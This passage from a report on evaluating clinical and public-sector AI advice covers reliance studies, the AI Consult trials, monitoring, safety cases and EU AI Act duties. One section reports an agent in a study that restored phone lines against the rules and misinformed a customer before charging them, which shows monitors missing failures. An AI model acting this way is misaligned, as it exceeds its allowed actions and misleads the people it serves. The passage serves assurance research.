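The planted errors may also have been unusually easy for the three models to detect. If a shared weakness made all three miss an error that a model had made by itself, the physician would see a favourable rating next to wrong advice, which might make the error harder to catch. Researchers would need to repeat the trial with errors of this kind to test whether this happens.

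### When explanations increase deference

Developers often add explanations so that readers can judge whether to accept the advice. A skin disease study led by Orson Xu, published in Nature Medicine in August 2026, found that these explanations can backfire. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) describe the design in an earlier version, *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*.

Researchers asked 623 members of the public to decide whether each of 12 photographs showed melanoma (a dangerous skin cancer) or a harmless mole. An image classifier was right about ten photographs and wrong about two. Participants saw its prediction in one of four forms, and the researchers compared their accuracy with and without the prediction.

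| What participants saw | Change in accuracy when the AI was right | Change when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The prediction and the AI's confidence | +8.6 points | −14.6 points |
| The prediction and a heat map of the important areas | +9.5 points | −15.3 points |
| The prediction and similar images | +10.9 points | −17.0 points |
| The prediction and a language model's explanation | +13.4 points | −21.1 points |

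*The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* (2026), Columbia DBMI's account of the published study, gives the same effects for the language model's explanations, about 13% and 21%.

The formula for net gain shows why the explanations could still look like a success. With ten right predictions in twelve, the language model's explanations raised accuracy by (10/12) × 13.4 − (2/12) × 21.1, or about 7.7 points. The prediction and confidence alone raised it by about 4.7. A developer who looked only at average accuracy would choose the explanations, even though they lowered accuracy the most when the AI was wrong. The average also counts a missed melanoma as no worse than a false alarm, and most of the improvement came from recognising harmless moles.

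The study also tested 153 primary care physicians on a harder task, naming a skin disease from a photograph. According to Zewe's account for MIT News, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, wrong AI advice did not mislead the physicians, and they did best when shown only the AI's prediction. This may be partly because the task was so hard that wrong advice could not lower their accuracy much. Without AI, their first diagnosis was correct only 11.5% of the time. Experience probably helped too, because medical students who did the same task deferred more to wrong advice.

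Physicians and the public both deferred more to the AI's suggestion when they saw it before forming their own view. Columbia DBMI reports that the effect in physicians was particularly strong when the suggestion came with a language model's explanation. Zewe says it might be more effective to require users to make a diagnosis before the AI suggests other possibilities.

### When step-by-step explanations help

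A study of radiologists seems to support the opposite conclusion. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy in radiology* (2026), Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 cases, each with a short description and at least one scan. A control group worked without AI. The others received advice from GPT-4 as a short answer, a list of five possible diagnoses with reasons, or a step-by-step explanation leading to one diagnosis.

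Radiologists who received the step-by-step explanations were right 12.2 percentage points more often than the control group, 7.2 points more often than those who received the short answer, and 9.7 points more often than those who received the list.

The data on how often radiologists' diagnoses matched the AI's only partly support the researchers' conclusion that seeing the steps helped radiologists recognise mistakes. When the AI's diagnosis was wrong, radiologists followed it 30.4% of the time with the step-by-step explanation and 25.0% to 30.6% of the time with the short answer. With the list, they followed a wrong first suggestion 63.3% to 80.0% of the time, depending on whether the accompanying explanation was correct. The step-by-step explanation was therefore much better than the list at preventing this kind of error, but no better than the short answer.

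Some of the improvement came from the model being more accurate. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step raised its accuracy from 75% to 80%, while the first diagnosis on its list was right only 65% of the time. The advantage of the step-by-step format remained after a statistical adjustment for these differences, but it was no longer significant when the researchers looked only at cases where all three versions were equally right or wrong. That restriction left fewer cases in which advice could make a difference.

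The radiology and dermatology studies may conflict largely because asking for an explanation also changed the diagnosis in the radiology study. In the dermatology study, a separate classifier made the prediction and the language model only explained it, so the explanation could change the reader's mind but not the prediction. A developer who wants to know whether explanations help readers should keep the diagnosis the same and change only the explanation.

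Effects also vary among experts. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, explanations raised the average accuracy of 76 dermatologists from 79.9% to 82.7%, but while 34 of them did better with the explanations, 20 did worse.

In the radiology study, the model alone did better than every group of radiologists. Medical Economics describes a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies that found no advantage for physicians working with AI over AI alone. A trial of an advice system should therefore compare readers with and without the AI and also report how the AI performs alone. If the AI alone does better, either the readers are rejecting good advice or the system is presenting it badly.

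### Advice that people trusted but that did not change their decisions

Readers' opinions of advice are a poor guide to its effect. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), Maier, Wong and colleagues asked people how they would divide a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Participants first discussed the decision with GPT-5.5 or another participant, or received no advice. The researchers promised to carry out the winner's choice with real money.

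Participants rated the AI as much more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers. It wrote about eight times as many words and was more likely to give reasons. It also supported what the person already wanted to do in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers.

Average donations were £25.80 after AI advice, £28.30 after human advice and £30.40 with no advice. None of the differences was statistically significant. Each group had only about 140 people, so the experiment can't rule out an effect of a few pounds, but it showed no sign of the large influence the ratings might suggest.

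Maier and colleagues think the advice itself may explain this. When advisers suggested an amount to donate, the averages were almost identical, at £36.70 for the AI and £35.90 for people. But when the researchers asked the AI to make the decision itself, it gave the full £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. Testing the model alone would have suggested that it would argue for giving everything away, but in conversation it adapted to what users wanted.

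No donation was right or wrong, so the formula for wrong decisions does not apply here. Much policy advice also concerns choices with no right or wrong answer. Researchers can still measure whether the advice changes what people choose, but someone has to decide whether that change is desirable.

### Measuring appropriate reliance

People rely on advice appropriately if they accept it when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments that tried to measure this. It distinguishes appropriate reliance from trust, which researchers usually measure with questionnaires. A person can override a system they trust, or follow one they distrust because they have no time to do anything else.

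A simple measure is how often people agree with the AI. This says little about appropriate reliance, because someone may agree with wrong advice or may have reached the same answer independently. Researchers can learn more by recording each decision before and after the person sees the advice. Suppose that they collect 200 such decisions, with these invented results:

| Advice | First decision | Number | Right after advice | Wrong after advice |
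|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 120 | 120 | 0 |
| Right | Wrong | 40 | 30 | 10 |
| Wrong | Right | 24 | 15 | 9 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 16 | 0 | 16 |

Relative AI reliance is the share of wrong first decisions that people fix after correct advice, which here is 30 out of 40, or 75%. Relative self-reliance is the share of correct first decisions that people keep despite wrong advice, which here is 15 out of 24, or 62.5%. An ideal reader would score 100% on both. Someone who always followed the AI would score 100% for AI reliance and 0% for self-reliance.

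An older approach counts every wrong decision after wrong advice as over-reliance. In the example, that is 25 out of 40, or 62.5%, the same as h. In 16 of those 25 cases, the person was already wrong before seeing the advice, and in the other nine, the person abandoned a correct decision. Both figures are useful, since h shows how often readers fail to catch wrong advice and relative self-reliance shows how often wrong advice overturns a correct decision.

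Asking people to record a decision before they see the advice can itself change the result. In the dermatology study, people deferred less when they had formed their own view first. Of the 22 experiments in the review, 20 used this method, so their results may understate reliance on a product that shows its advice immediately. The method suits AI Consult better, because the clinician has often entered a diagnosis or prescription before the comment appears, and the record can keep the entry as it was before and after the comment.

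The evidence also comes mostly from people with little at stake. Twenty of the experiments used novices, and seven used simulated AI. Raees and Papangelis list some measures that improved reliance, such as making people think before they see the advice or offering a second opinion. They found weaker evidence for explanations based on examples or important features, which had no clear effect on appropriate reliance.

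### Why repeated exposure changes the effect

Most of these experiments measured people's behaviour over a few cases. A clinician who sees AI comments many times a day may learn which comments to ignore, stop checking them, or become tired of alerts. In the invented example at the start of this section, the tool helped while less than 29% of its advice was wrong. If clinicians stop checking and h rises from 45% to 80%, that limit falls to about 14%, even if the model never changes.

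Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, separate four effects that a single average would mix together. Suppose that researchers measure the share of correct decisions in the twelfth week of a trial:

| Clinicians' experience of the tool | Correct decisions in week 12 |
|---|---|
| Never had it | 80% |
| Have it for the first time this week | 88% |
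| Have had it every week | 83% |
| Had it every week until now, but not this week | 76% |

The immediate effect is the difference between first-time users and clinicians who never had the tool, which is +8 points. The habituation effect is the difference between long-term and first-time users, which is −5 points. Their sum is the global effect of +3 points, the benefit of using the tool all the time. The skilling effect is the difference between clinicians who have just lost the tool and those who never had it. It is −4 points, which suggests that the clinicians who lost the tool have become worse at working alone.

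A short experiment would measure a benefit of close to 8 points, although the lasting benefit is only 3. A longer trial can also mislead if it shows or hides the advice at random for each patient, because the clinicians making the comparison decisions without advice have also used the tool. If that experience has the same effects as using the tool continuously, the trial compares 83% with 76% and measures a benefit of 7 points. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with changes in behaviour over time.

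One proposed design gives some clinicians the tool throughout, gives others no access, and has the rest start or stop using it at different times. Researchers can then estimate all four effects. The design needs more clinicians than a simple comparison between users and non-users, so a small clinic network might not be able to run it.

If the results show that a tool is harmful at first but becomes useful with practice, clinicians could train on invented cases before using it with patients. If the benefit fades, the organisation would need to find out whether clinicians are accepting too much advice or ignoring too much, because either can cause the decline. It could then retrain them or show advice only where it is most likely to help.

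Wang and Baiocchi's method assumes that the algorithm stays the same throughout the trial and recommends one of two options. Advice from language models is usually more varied, and suppliers regularly replace the models. Clinicians may keep the habits they formed with the old version when the new one starts making different mistakes.

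## Trials in real use and monitoring after release

Researchers have studied AI Consult three times in Penda's clinics, with real patients and with clinicians who used the tool for weeks or months.

| Study | Version of AI Consult | What the researchers examined |
|---|---|---|
| Safety review, July to September 2024 | First version, which clinicians opened with a button | 1,469 records of visits in which clinicians used the tool |
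| Quality study, January to April 2025 | Second version, running in the background | 39,849 visits to clinicians with or without the tool |
| Randomised trial, April to July 2025 | Second version | 9,691 patients of 103 clinicians |

### Harmful advice in the first version

In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) asked a panel of physicians to compare each clinician's notes before and after the AI's comment. Sivanathan and colleagues take their 7.8% rate of harmful advice from this Kenyan study. At least part of the harmful advice appeared in the final notes in 67 of 115 cases (58%). The clinicians' first notes contained a risk in 547 records, and clinicians removed all or part of that risk in only 118 of them (22%) after reading the AI's comment.

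Clinicians therefore seem to follow harmful advice more readily than good advice, but the two percentages are not quite comparable. If a comment endorses a mistake already in the notes, the clinician "follows" it by doing nothing, whereas following advice that removes a risk always means changing the plan. The researchers re-examined the cases the panel had considered most serious and found that most were omissions, such as endorsing a wrong treatment that the clinician had already entered.

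The review also had no comparison group, and clinicians chose when to press the button, so it can't show whether the tool improved care.

### Fewer errors in the notes

For the quality study, Penda gave the second version to about half the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. Korom and colleagues then asked 108 physicians to rate the notes from 5,666 randomly chosen visits, without telling them which clinicians had the tool.

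In the main study period, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (95% confidence interval 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7% to 18%). The researchers estimate that the tool prevents one diagnostic error in every 18 visits and one treatment error in every 14. Together, these figures imply that diagnostic errors fell from about 35% of visits to 29%, and treatment errors from about 57% to 49%.

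That would be a large benefit, but the physicians saw only the notes. Clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes, with a median of about 600 characters by the end of the study compared with 490, and AI Consult prompts for missing details. A clinician who listened to a child's chest but didn't write it down would score worse than one who listened and recorded it.

Pairs of physicians who rated the same visit agreed on whether it contained an error only a little more often than expected by chance (kappa 0.22 to 0.29). This disagreement adds noise but shouldn't favour either group. OpenAI, which makes the underlying model, funded the study, selected the physicians and took part in the analysis, so an independent trial was important.

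The benefit also depended on how Penda introduced the tool. In February, treatment errors were only 4% lower with the tool, and the confidence interval included zero. Penda then appointed a champion in each clinic, coached clinicians individually and told them how often they left red alerts unresolved compared with their colleagues. Penda had also been making the software faster, so coaching may not explain the whole improvement. A clinic network that installed the same software without this effort could not assume it would get the 13% reduction.

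### The randomised trial

Agweyu and colleagues randomly assigned 52 clinicians to use AI Consult and 51 to work without it. Their main measure was treatment failure within 14 days, defined as a return visit with unresolved symptoms, an unplanned referral or trip to emergency care, or an adverse event such as a missed diagnosis or death. Research assistants telephoned patients on days 3 and 14 without knowing each patient's group, and family physicians decided which events counted as treatment failure. The Gates Foundation funded the trial, and OpenAI had no role in its design or analysis.

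Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it, so the raw odds of failure were about 8% higher with the tool. After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and between clinicians, the odds were 23% lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The interval includes 1, which would mean no difference, so the trial did not establish a benefit.

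### Why the two results point in opposite directions

The most likely reason is that the two groups had different proportions of patients from each clinic. The trial randomised clinicians, and patients joined the group of whichever clinician saw them. The Zimmerman clinic had 1,088 patients in the tool group and 401 in the control group, while the Pipeline clinic had 90 and 585. If the clinics that supplied more of the tool group's patients already had higher failure rates, the tool group would look worse even if the tool helped at every clinic.

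An invented example with two clinics shows how this works:

| Clinic | Failures with the tool | Failures without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Sicker patients | 30 of 1,000 (3.0%) | 16 of 400 (4.0%) |
| Healthier patients | 3 of 400 (0.75%) | 10 of 1,000 (1.0%) |
| Both | 33 of 1,400 (2.4%) | 26 of 1,400 (1.9%) |

The tool cuts failures by a quarter in each clinic, yet the overall failure rate is higher with the tool because most patients in the tool group came from the clinic with sicker patients. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. The trial's adjusted analysis gives each clinic and each clinician a separate baseline, so it mainly compares patients within the same clinic. A few clinicians with many patients and unusual failure rates could distort the overall rates in the same way.

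Estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured the tool, which is consistent with this explanation. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the average.

Agweyu and colleagues report that the result is compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. This range is a better summary than the raw rates alone, which make the tool look slightly harmful, or the 0.77 alone, which makes it look clearly useful.

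The researchers also call the tool "safe" in the trial's abstract, because reviewers attributed none of the serious adverse events to it. With no events attributed to the tool among 4,693 patients, the formula for failure-free tests gives an upper limit of about 1 in 1,570 on the rate of serious harm, assuming that patients are independent and that reviewers would have recognised every harm. With 400,000 visits a year at Penda, that limit would still allow about 255 serious harms annually. The researchers caution that the trial was too small to detect rare harms.

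### What clinicians did after 1,000 red alerts

In the trial, a panel of Kenyan family physicians also reviewed 1,000 red alerts. They judged the advice, what the clinician did with it, and whether that choice was justified.

| What the panel judged | Result |
|---|---|
| The advice | 91.8% safe and appropriate or mostly so, 4.0% neutral, 4.2% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree |
| The clinician's response | 19.5% followed it fully, 57.3% partly and 23.2% not at all |
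| The choice to follow it or not | 28.4% justified, 71.6% not justified |

Most of the 716 unjustified choices did not involve following bad advice, though some may have. Only 82 alerts fell outside the two "safe" ratings, and clinicians fully followed only 195 alerts. Even if the panel judged the choices in all of those cases unjustified, there were at least 439 others in which the clinician did not fully follow safe advice and, in the panel's view, had no good reason.

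The failure rates alone could not have revealed this, because they would be similar in the two groups whether clinicians sensibly ignored poor advice from the tool or ignored good advice. Penda would need a better model in the first case, and better alerts or more coaching in the second. The review suggests that clinicians were ignoring good advice, at least for red alerts.

The panel worked from records, so it may not have known that a medicine was out of stock or that a patient could not afford a test. It also examined only cases in which the tool raised a red alert, so its findings can't show how often the tool failed to raise one when it should have.

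### How many patients an outcome trial needs

The trial had enough patients to detect a halving of the failure rate, from 2% to 1%. A more modest benefit might be a fall from 2.0% to 1.8%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two rates p₁ and p₂ at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

For 0.020 and 0.018, this is 7.84 × 0.037276 / 0.000004, or about 73,000 patients per group. That is roughly 30 times the 2,300 or so needed for a fall from 2% to 1%, a difference five times as large.

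These figures treat patients as independent, but patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results. If each clinician sees m patients and the correlation between their results is ρ, the trial needs 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as many patients. Agweyu and colleagues planned for about 90 patients per clinician and a multiplier of 1.5, which implies that ρ is about 0.0056. At that correlation, one clinician's patients provide no more information than 1/ρ, or about 178, independent patients, however many the clinician sees. A trial of this design would therefore need more than 400 clinicians in each group. Penda has just over 100 clinicians in total, so running the trial for longer would not be enough.

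Better clinical reasoning may change patient outcomes very little, because many patients have conditions that improve without much treatment, as trial co-author Alastair Denniston points out in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*.

Some outcomes can look better when care is worse. In the quality study, 7.9% of patients who received inappropriate medicines sought care outside Penda, compared with 12.3% of those who received only appropriate ones. Korom and colleagues suggest that patients were judging whether they had got the medicine they wanted. If Penda had used these outside visits to measure quality, it might have rewarded unnecessary prescriptions.

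Outcomes are still worth measuring, because doing so can reveal a large harm that nobody predicted and helps evaluators avoid mistaking better notes for better care. In the trial, the odds that reviewers would consider a treatment plan appropriate were 1.71 times as high with the tool as without it. Yet among 315 patients with fever, correct antibiotic use was no better with the tool (42%) than without it (46%). That group was small, so the trial may have missed an improvement in prescribing.

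### What a monitor should record

During the first month of the quality study, an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died after a visit to a clinician who had AI Consult. The tool had produced several red alerts recommending oxygen and rechecking the infant's breathing. Korom and colleagues could not tell whether the clinician saw them, because the software did not yet record acknowledgements or display red alerts reliably. Someone reading a log of only the model's output would probably have concluded that the clinician ignored a correct warning.

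To investigate such a case, an organisation needs a record of every step.

| What to record | Why it matters | What an ordinary log may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Question | The fault may lie in the notes, not the advice | The notes as they stood when the software sent them, before later edits |
| Sources | An outdated guideline can produce wrong advice | The passages and edition that the model received |
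| Model version | Test results apply to a particular version | Changes to the instructions, settings or alert thresholds under the same model name |
| Text shown | Nobody can act on an alert that never appeared | Whether and when the text reached the screen, and whether anyone opened it |
| Adherence | Ignored advice and bad advice need different remedies | Partial changes, and whether a person who clicked "acknowledge" read the message |
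| Decision | The advice matters only if it affects what someone does | The reason for the decision, such as a missing medicine |
| Later outcome | Some harms appear only after the visit | Patients who got worse and went elsewhere |

The times also matter because some Penda clinicians typed up their visits after the patient had left to collect medicines. Without the times, a warning that arrived too late would look like one the clinician ignored.

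Collecting outcomes takes more work than logging text. Penda's routine follow-up calls reached fewer than 40% of patients. In the trial, research assistants made daily calls to patients they had not reached, and lost contact with fewer than 1%.

No log can fully capture the reader's reasoning. Dykstra (2026), in *Accountable partial understanding*, notes that a log is evidence of recorded events but not of intent or omitted context. In the 2024 safety review, for example, a clinician might have planned a change but not typed it before reading the AI's comment. A reviewer comparing the notes before and after would then credit the AI with the clinician's own idea. Penda could ask clinicians to pick a reason from a list whenever they dismiss a red alert, but busy clinicians might just choose the first option.

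Dykstra also recommends that an AI system not control the evidence used to judge its actions. For AI Consult, this would mean storing the records where neither the model nor the team responsible for its results can edit them.

### When no monitor raises a flag

Penda tracks the "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which the tool's last response in any category is red. For comparison, the software ran in "shadow mode" for clinicians without the tool, recording its responses without showing them. By the end of the quality study, the rate was about 20% for clinicians with the tool and 40% for those without it.

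This measure helps find alerts that clinicians don't see or don't act on, but not problems that the model misses. Physicians found treatment errors in 68.1% of visits whose last treatment response was red, but also in 33.6% of those that ended in green. For the choice of diagnostic tests, the error rate was about 30% whatever the colour. Clinicians who want a better score might also learn to write notes that avoid alerts, without changing the care they give.

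Adding monitors helps, but some failures can still get past all of them. *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (Huang, 2026) applied four kinds of check to 456 recorded runs in which an AI agent helped a simulated customer with a phone problem.

| Checks in use | Runs flagged by at least one | Runs not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Did the run reach the right result? | 231 | 225 |
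| Also: did the agent break any written rule? | 391 | 65 |
| Also: did the agent's information support what it did? | 401 | 55 |
| Also: did the run resemble earlier failures? | 407 | 49 |

In 30 runs, the agent restored a phone line after reading that its contract had ended. The rules forbid this, but the first check counted 22 of those runs as successes. In another run, the agent told the customer that plenty of data remained and then charged $2 for more. This broke none of the written rules, but the third check found it because the purchase contradicted the agent's own information.

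Huang concludes that the 49 unflagged runs "are not evidence of compliance", because each check covers only the failures it was designed to find. For example, none would detect that someone had selected true facts to mislead the agent. The 407 flagged runs aren't all bad, since some rules relied on information the agent didn't have and the fourth check produced false alarms.

A visit with no red alert, complaint or safety report may also contain a serious error. To estimate how many do, Penda would need clinicians to review a random sample of these visits, not only the cases that a monitor selects. A selective check may reveal little; in one configuration, Yorke's review rule flagged only 0.9% of outputs.

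Repeated cases also provide less evidence than the same number of independent ones. In Huang's data, the agent never broke a rule against making several tool calls in one message. The data covered 456 runs, made up of four attempts at each of 114 tasks. Treating every run as independent gives an upper limit of 0.66% on the rate of violations, while counting only tasks gives 2.6%. Penda's reviewers would likewise learn less from 300 visits to one clinician than from 300 spread across the network.

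### What a model update does to old evidence

Huang treats the model, its instructions, documents, tools, permissions and surroundings as one deployment, and a change to any of them may change how the deployment behaves. In the phone example, a filter that blocks forbidden restorations would guarantee that the agent never makes one, provided every request passes through the filter and the records it relies on are kept. That guarantee covers only the system with the filter, so it can't simply be combined with the other results, which came from the system without it.

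AI Consult has changed in similar ways. Besides moving to the second version, Penda revised the instructions and alert thresholds during the first month of the quality study. The trial report identifies the model as the May 2025 release of GPT-4o, although enrolment began on 22 April. If the model changed in the first weeks, the trial results average over two versions of it.

The trial appeared in June 2026, almost a year after the last patient enrolled, and much better models were available by then. Agweyu and colleagues describe their results as a benchmark for one point in time, not a fixed estimate of what the tool can do. A newer model would probably give better advice, but it could also write longer comments or raise more alerts, and clinicians might respond differently.

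Some of the old evidence still applies after an update. If the software around the model stays the same, tests showing that red alerts reach the screen should still hold. Developers can rerun a fixed set of test cases overnight, run the new model in shadow mode alongside the old one, and ask physicians to review visits where the two disagree. The clinicians' response is harder to check, because they don't see the new model's advice in shadow mode. Laboratory studies of reliance suggest that readers' habits can cancel out an improvement in the advice, so a cautious organisation would give the new version to a few clinicians first and compare how they respond.

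Monitoring has to detect when a change means that earlier evidence no longer applies. Dykstra calls the time this takes "invalidation latency". Auditors can measure it by deliberately changing a prompt or removing a data source and timing how long the system takes to detect the change. A delay can affect many patients. Penda's system makes more than 8,000 model calls a day, so if the supplier changed the model and Penda noticed a week later, over 56,000 responses would have come from an untested version.

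### Safety cases that update automatically

Zhao's *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* proposes a "living" safety case that software keeps up to date. Each piece of evidence becomes a machine-readable record of a property, how it was measured, the result and the conditions under which it holds, along with a digital fingerprint of the exact model or dataset. When a component changes, the software recalculates or rechecks every claim that depends on it.

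Zhao's example is a chatbot that answers questions from a collection of documents. The collection starts with 8,000 documents and an accuracy score of 95%. Developers add 2,000 documents with a score of 80%, and the software calculates a new score:

(0.95 × 8,000 + 0.80 × 2,000) / 10,000 = 0.92

After release, a monitor checks a sample of 1,000 live answers. The error rate has risen from 2% to 5%. The software alerts an engineer because the rate is above the 3% limit, and automatically restores the previous version because it is also above 4%.

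This is much faster than waiting for someone to revise a document, and developers can trace each claim to its evidence. But an automatic update can also go wrong. In the example, the 92% is an average over documents, not over the questions people ask. If half the questions concern the new documents, the relevant average is 87.5%. Neither figure measures how often the chatbot's answers are right, since it can misread an accurate document.

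Restoring the old version may not help either. In the example, errors probably rose because users had started asking about topics that the documents didn't cover well, and an older version would probably have the same gap. The organisation would need to add documents on those topics or have the chatbot decline those questions.

The monitor also depends on an automated fact-checker, which can make the same mistakes as the chatbot. Samples vary by chance, so even if the true error rate stayed at 2%, about one sample in 50 would reach the 3% limit. The factual error rate does not count omissions.

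Zhao acknowledges that the method works best for quantifiable evidence, and presents the chatbot as an illustration, not proof that the method works generally. For other evidence, such as judgments of whether advice is appropriate, Zhao suggests requiring a signed expert review before release. Much of the evidence about AI Consult is of this kind, so frequent updates could leave Penda waiting for physicians to review the new version or relying on reviews of an older one.

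Huang instead proposes a ledger that marks each requirement as established, addressed but not established, or unaddressed. Evidence from one version can't establish a requirement for another unless someone justifies the transfer. Unlike Zhao's method, this doesn't carry averages forward, but after every update many entries would lose their support until someone repeated the tests. Neither method can check a requirement that nobody has written down. If the case for AI Consult omitted the requirement that clinicians must see the alerts, an automatic update wouldn't add it.

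## What regulators ask for, and what they leave open

Regulators can write down requirements that an organisation might otherwise overlook. After the classification experiment, Yorke analysed 37 official documents to see how far regulators do this for AI in public services. UK government and public bodies issued 19 of the documents, and EU institutions issued 18. The documents include the EU AI Act, the UK government's AI Playbook and guides for auditors.

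Each document had to be current in October 2026 and contain expectations about recording, disclosing or checking the use of AI. Yorke excluded drafts, consultation versions and blogs. Yorke then sorted passages into four groups by what they govern: decisions about using AI, its operation, work with other bodies, and accountability for it. Each group separated rules and procedures from resources such as staff and money.

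An AI assistant helped sort the passages, and Yorke checked every entry but reports no measure of whether a second person would have sorted them the same way. The experiment also shaped what Yorke looked for, so most of the gaps identified in the documents concern how they deal with problems the experiment had found. The analysis covers what the documents require or recommend, not what organisations do.

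### Tests without a set pass mark

The UK and EU documents both tell organisations to test AI outputs before use, monitor them, test again after changes and have people review them when the stakes are high. They leave much of the detail to the organisations.

| Check | What the documents contain | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Run the same prompt again | A guide by public audit offices recommends several runs; the AI Act requires consistent performance | How much disagreement is acceptable, and what to do about it |
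| Compare models or configurations | Guidance on comparing and evaluating models | Whether to report answers that change, or errors that every configuration shares |
| Leave out disputed cases | Nothing specific | Whether to report how the exclusions changed the score |
| Send uncertain outputs to a person | UK guidance describes this; the AI Act requires effective oversight | How to measure uncertainty, and whether the rule finds the wrong answers |
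| Check the overall conclusion | General duties to assess risk and fitness for purpose | Whether the conclusion survives reasonable changes to the set-up |

The UK's testing framework for the public sector gives an illustrative pass mark, under which reviewers should judge more than 80% of sampled outputs acceptable. A tool that misrepresented 190 of 1,000 consultation replies could meet that mark, even if most of the 190 came from one group of people.

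The same framework recommends testing whether non-technical users can spot fabricated, biased or irrelevant outputs. Such tests would produce evidence about the reader as well as the text, but the framework does not specify how many errors users should catch.

UK guidance mostly tells public bodies to check their own use of AI, while the EU places many testing duties on the provider, the organisation that develops a system or puts its name on it. A public body that builds a tool on a bought-in model can itself be the provider. UK bodies may also know less about what they are using, because the government's transparency template lets them leave the model specification blank for some off-the-shelf products.

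### Why rules about decisions can miss information

Suppose a parent replying to a consultation on food advertising objects to the proposal's cost and asks for clearer allergy labels. An AI tool files the reply only under cost. Officials report that few people mentioned allergies, and the minister drops the labelling proposal.

A right to have a decision explained would not help this parent much, because nobody made an individual decision about them and they cannot know which category the tool put their reply in. The minister could also give a full and honest explanation, based on the officials' report, without anyone discovering that the count was wrong.

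Yorke points out that classifying a statement changes where it appears in the organised account, but not the statement itself. In the UK Parliament, for example, ministers should confine their answers to the points in the question. If a tool labels an MP's question with only one of its concerns, a civil servant who relies on the label may prepare an answer that misses the others.

The AI Act's boundaries create a similar problem. Its strictest duties cover "high-risk" systems, including those for certain listed uses, such as deciding who can receive public benefits. Article 6 exempts some systems with a listed use if they do not materially influence the outcome, for instance because they only perform a preparatory task. A provider might argue that a tool summarising benefit applications is preparatory, even though the official reads the summary first and may read nothing else.

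There is good reason to limit what needs approval, because officials use search engines, spreadsheets and colleagues' notes before almost every decision and could do little work if each needed approval. Yorke would base the level of scrutiny on what people rely on the information for. Varying answers may be harmless when an official is exploring ideas, but they need closer examination when they affect policy priorities or how a department allocates money.

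### Four articles of the EU AI Act

In the EU AI Act, *Article 9* covers risk management and testing, *Article 14* covers human oversight, and *Article 15* covers accuracy. Article 26 covers deployers, the organisations that use a system. All four apply only to high-risk systems.

Article 9 requires providers to identify foreseeable risks, reduce them and judge the remaining risk acceptable, both for each hazard and overall. Before release, they must test the system against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" defined in advance. This prevents them from choosing the pass mark after seeing the results, but they can still choose a metric that ignores omissions if they can argue that it suits the system's purpose. Testing in real-world conditions is optional.

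Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and consistent performance throughout the system's life. The instructions for use must state the system's accuracy and how the provider measured it. For a system that sorts replies, accuracy might be the share of its labels that match human labels. The article does not define accuracy for a paragraph of advice, so the provider has to define it before measuring it.

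The Act recognises the risks of advice in Article 14, which covers the people who read a system's output. It requires providers to enable the people overseeing a system to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly and override it. Providers must also enable them to "remain aware" of automation bias, particularly when the system provides information or recommendations for human decisions.

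However, awareness of automation bias is a weak standard. In the Pakistani trial, planted errors misled even physicians trained to evaluate AI output. A provider could include a clear warning about the bias without knowing how many wrong decisions people still make. Article 14 also requires oversight to be effective. Evidence of this should arguably include a test with people, but the article doesn't specify one.

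Article 26 requires deployers to follow the instructions for use and to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must monitor the system and suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a risk as defined in the Act. They must also keep the automatic logs that they control for at least six months.

### Which EU duties apply now

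None of these four articles applies yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law that took effect in July, postponed them. The dates below come from that law and the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

| Duty | Date it applies |
|---|---|
| Bans on certain uses of AI, and a duty to support staff's understanding of AI | 2 February 2025, with later amendments |
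| Duties on providers of general-purpose AI models | 2 August 2025 |
| Transparency duties, such as telling people when they are dealing with an AI system | 2 August 2026, with an extension to 2 December 2026 for some older systems |
| Articles 9, 14, 15 and 26 for listed high-risk uses | 2 December 2027 |
| The same articles for AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

According to the National Law Review, the listed uses originally had a deadline of 2 August 2026, and the regulated products include medical devices. A tool like AI Consult would probably count as a medical device in the EU, which would make its deadline 2028.

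A system already on the market when the high-risk rules begin to apply will generally have to comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. For advice systems, much will depend on whether replacing the language model counts as a significant design change.

The European Union has weakened the only current duty that concerns readers of every kind of AI output. Under the amended AI Act, providers and deployers must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but they need not guarantee any particular level of it. An organisation can meet this duty by offering suitable training, without showing that staff make better use of AI advice.

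The same amendments affect advice in industrial plants. AI that manages critical infrastructure, such as the electricity supply, is high-risk if it is a "safety component". A system qualifies if its failure would endanger health or safety, but not if it is used only for non-safety aspects of user assistance. An assistant that finds manuals would probably fall outside the definition. One that recommends how to respond to a fault is harder to classify, because its failure is dangerous only if the operator follows the advice. Sorting consultation replies is not among the listed uses.

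### Safety cases in the English health service

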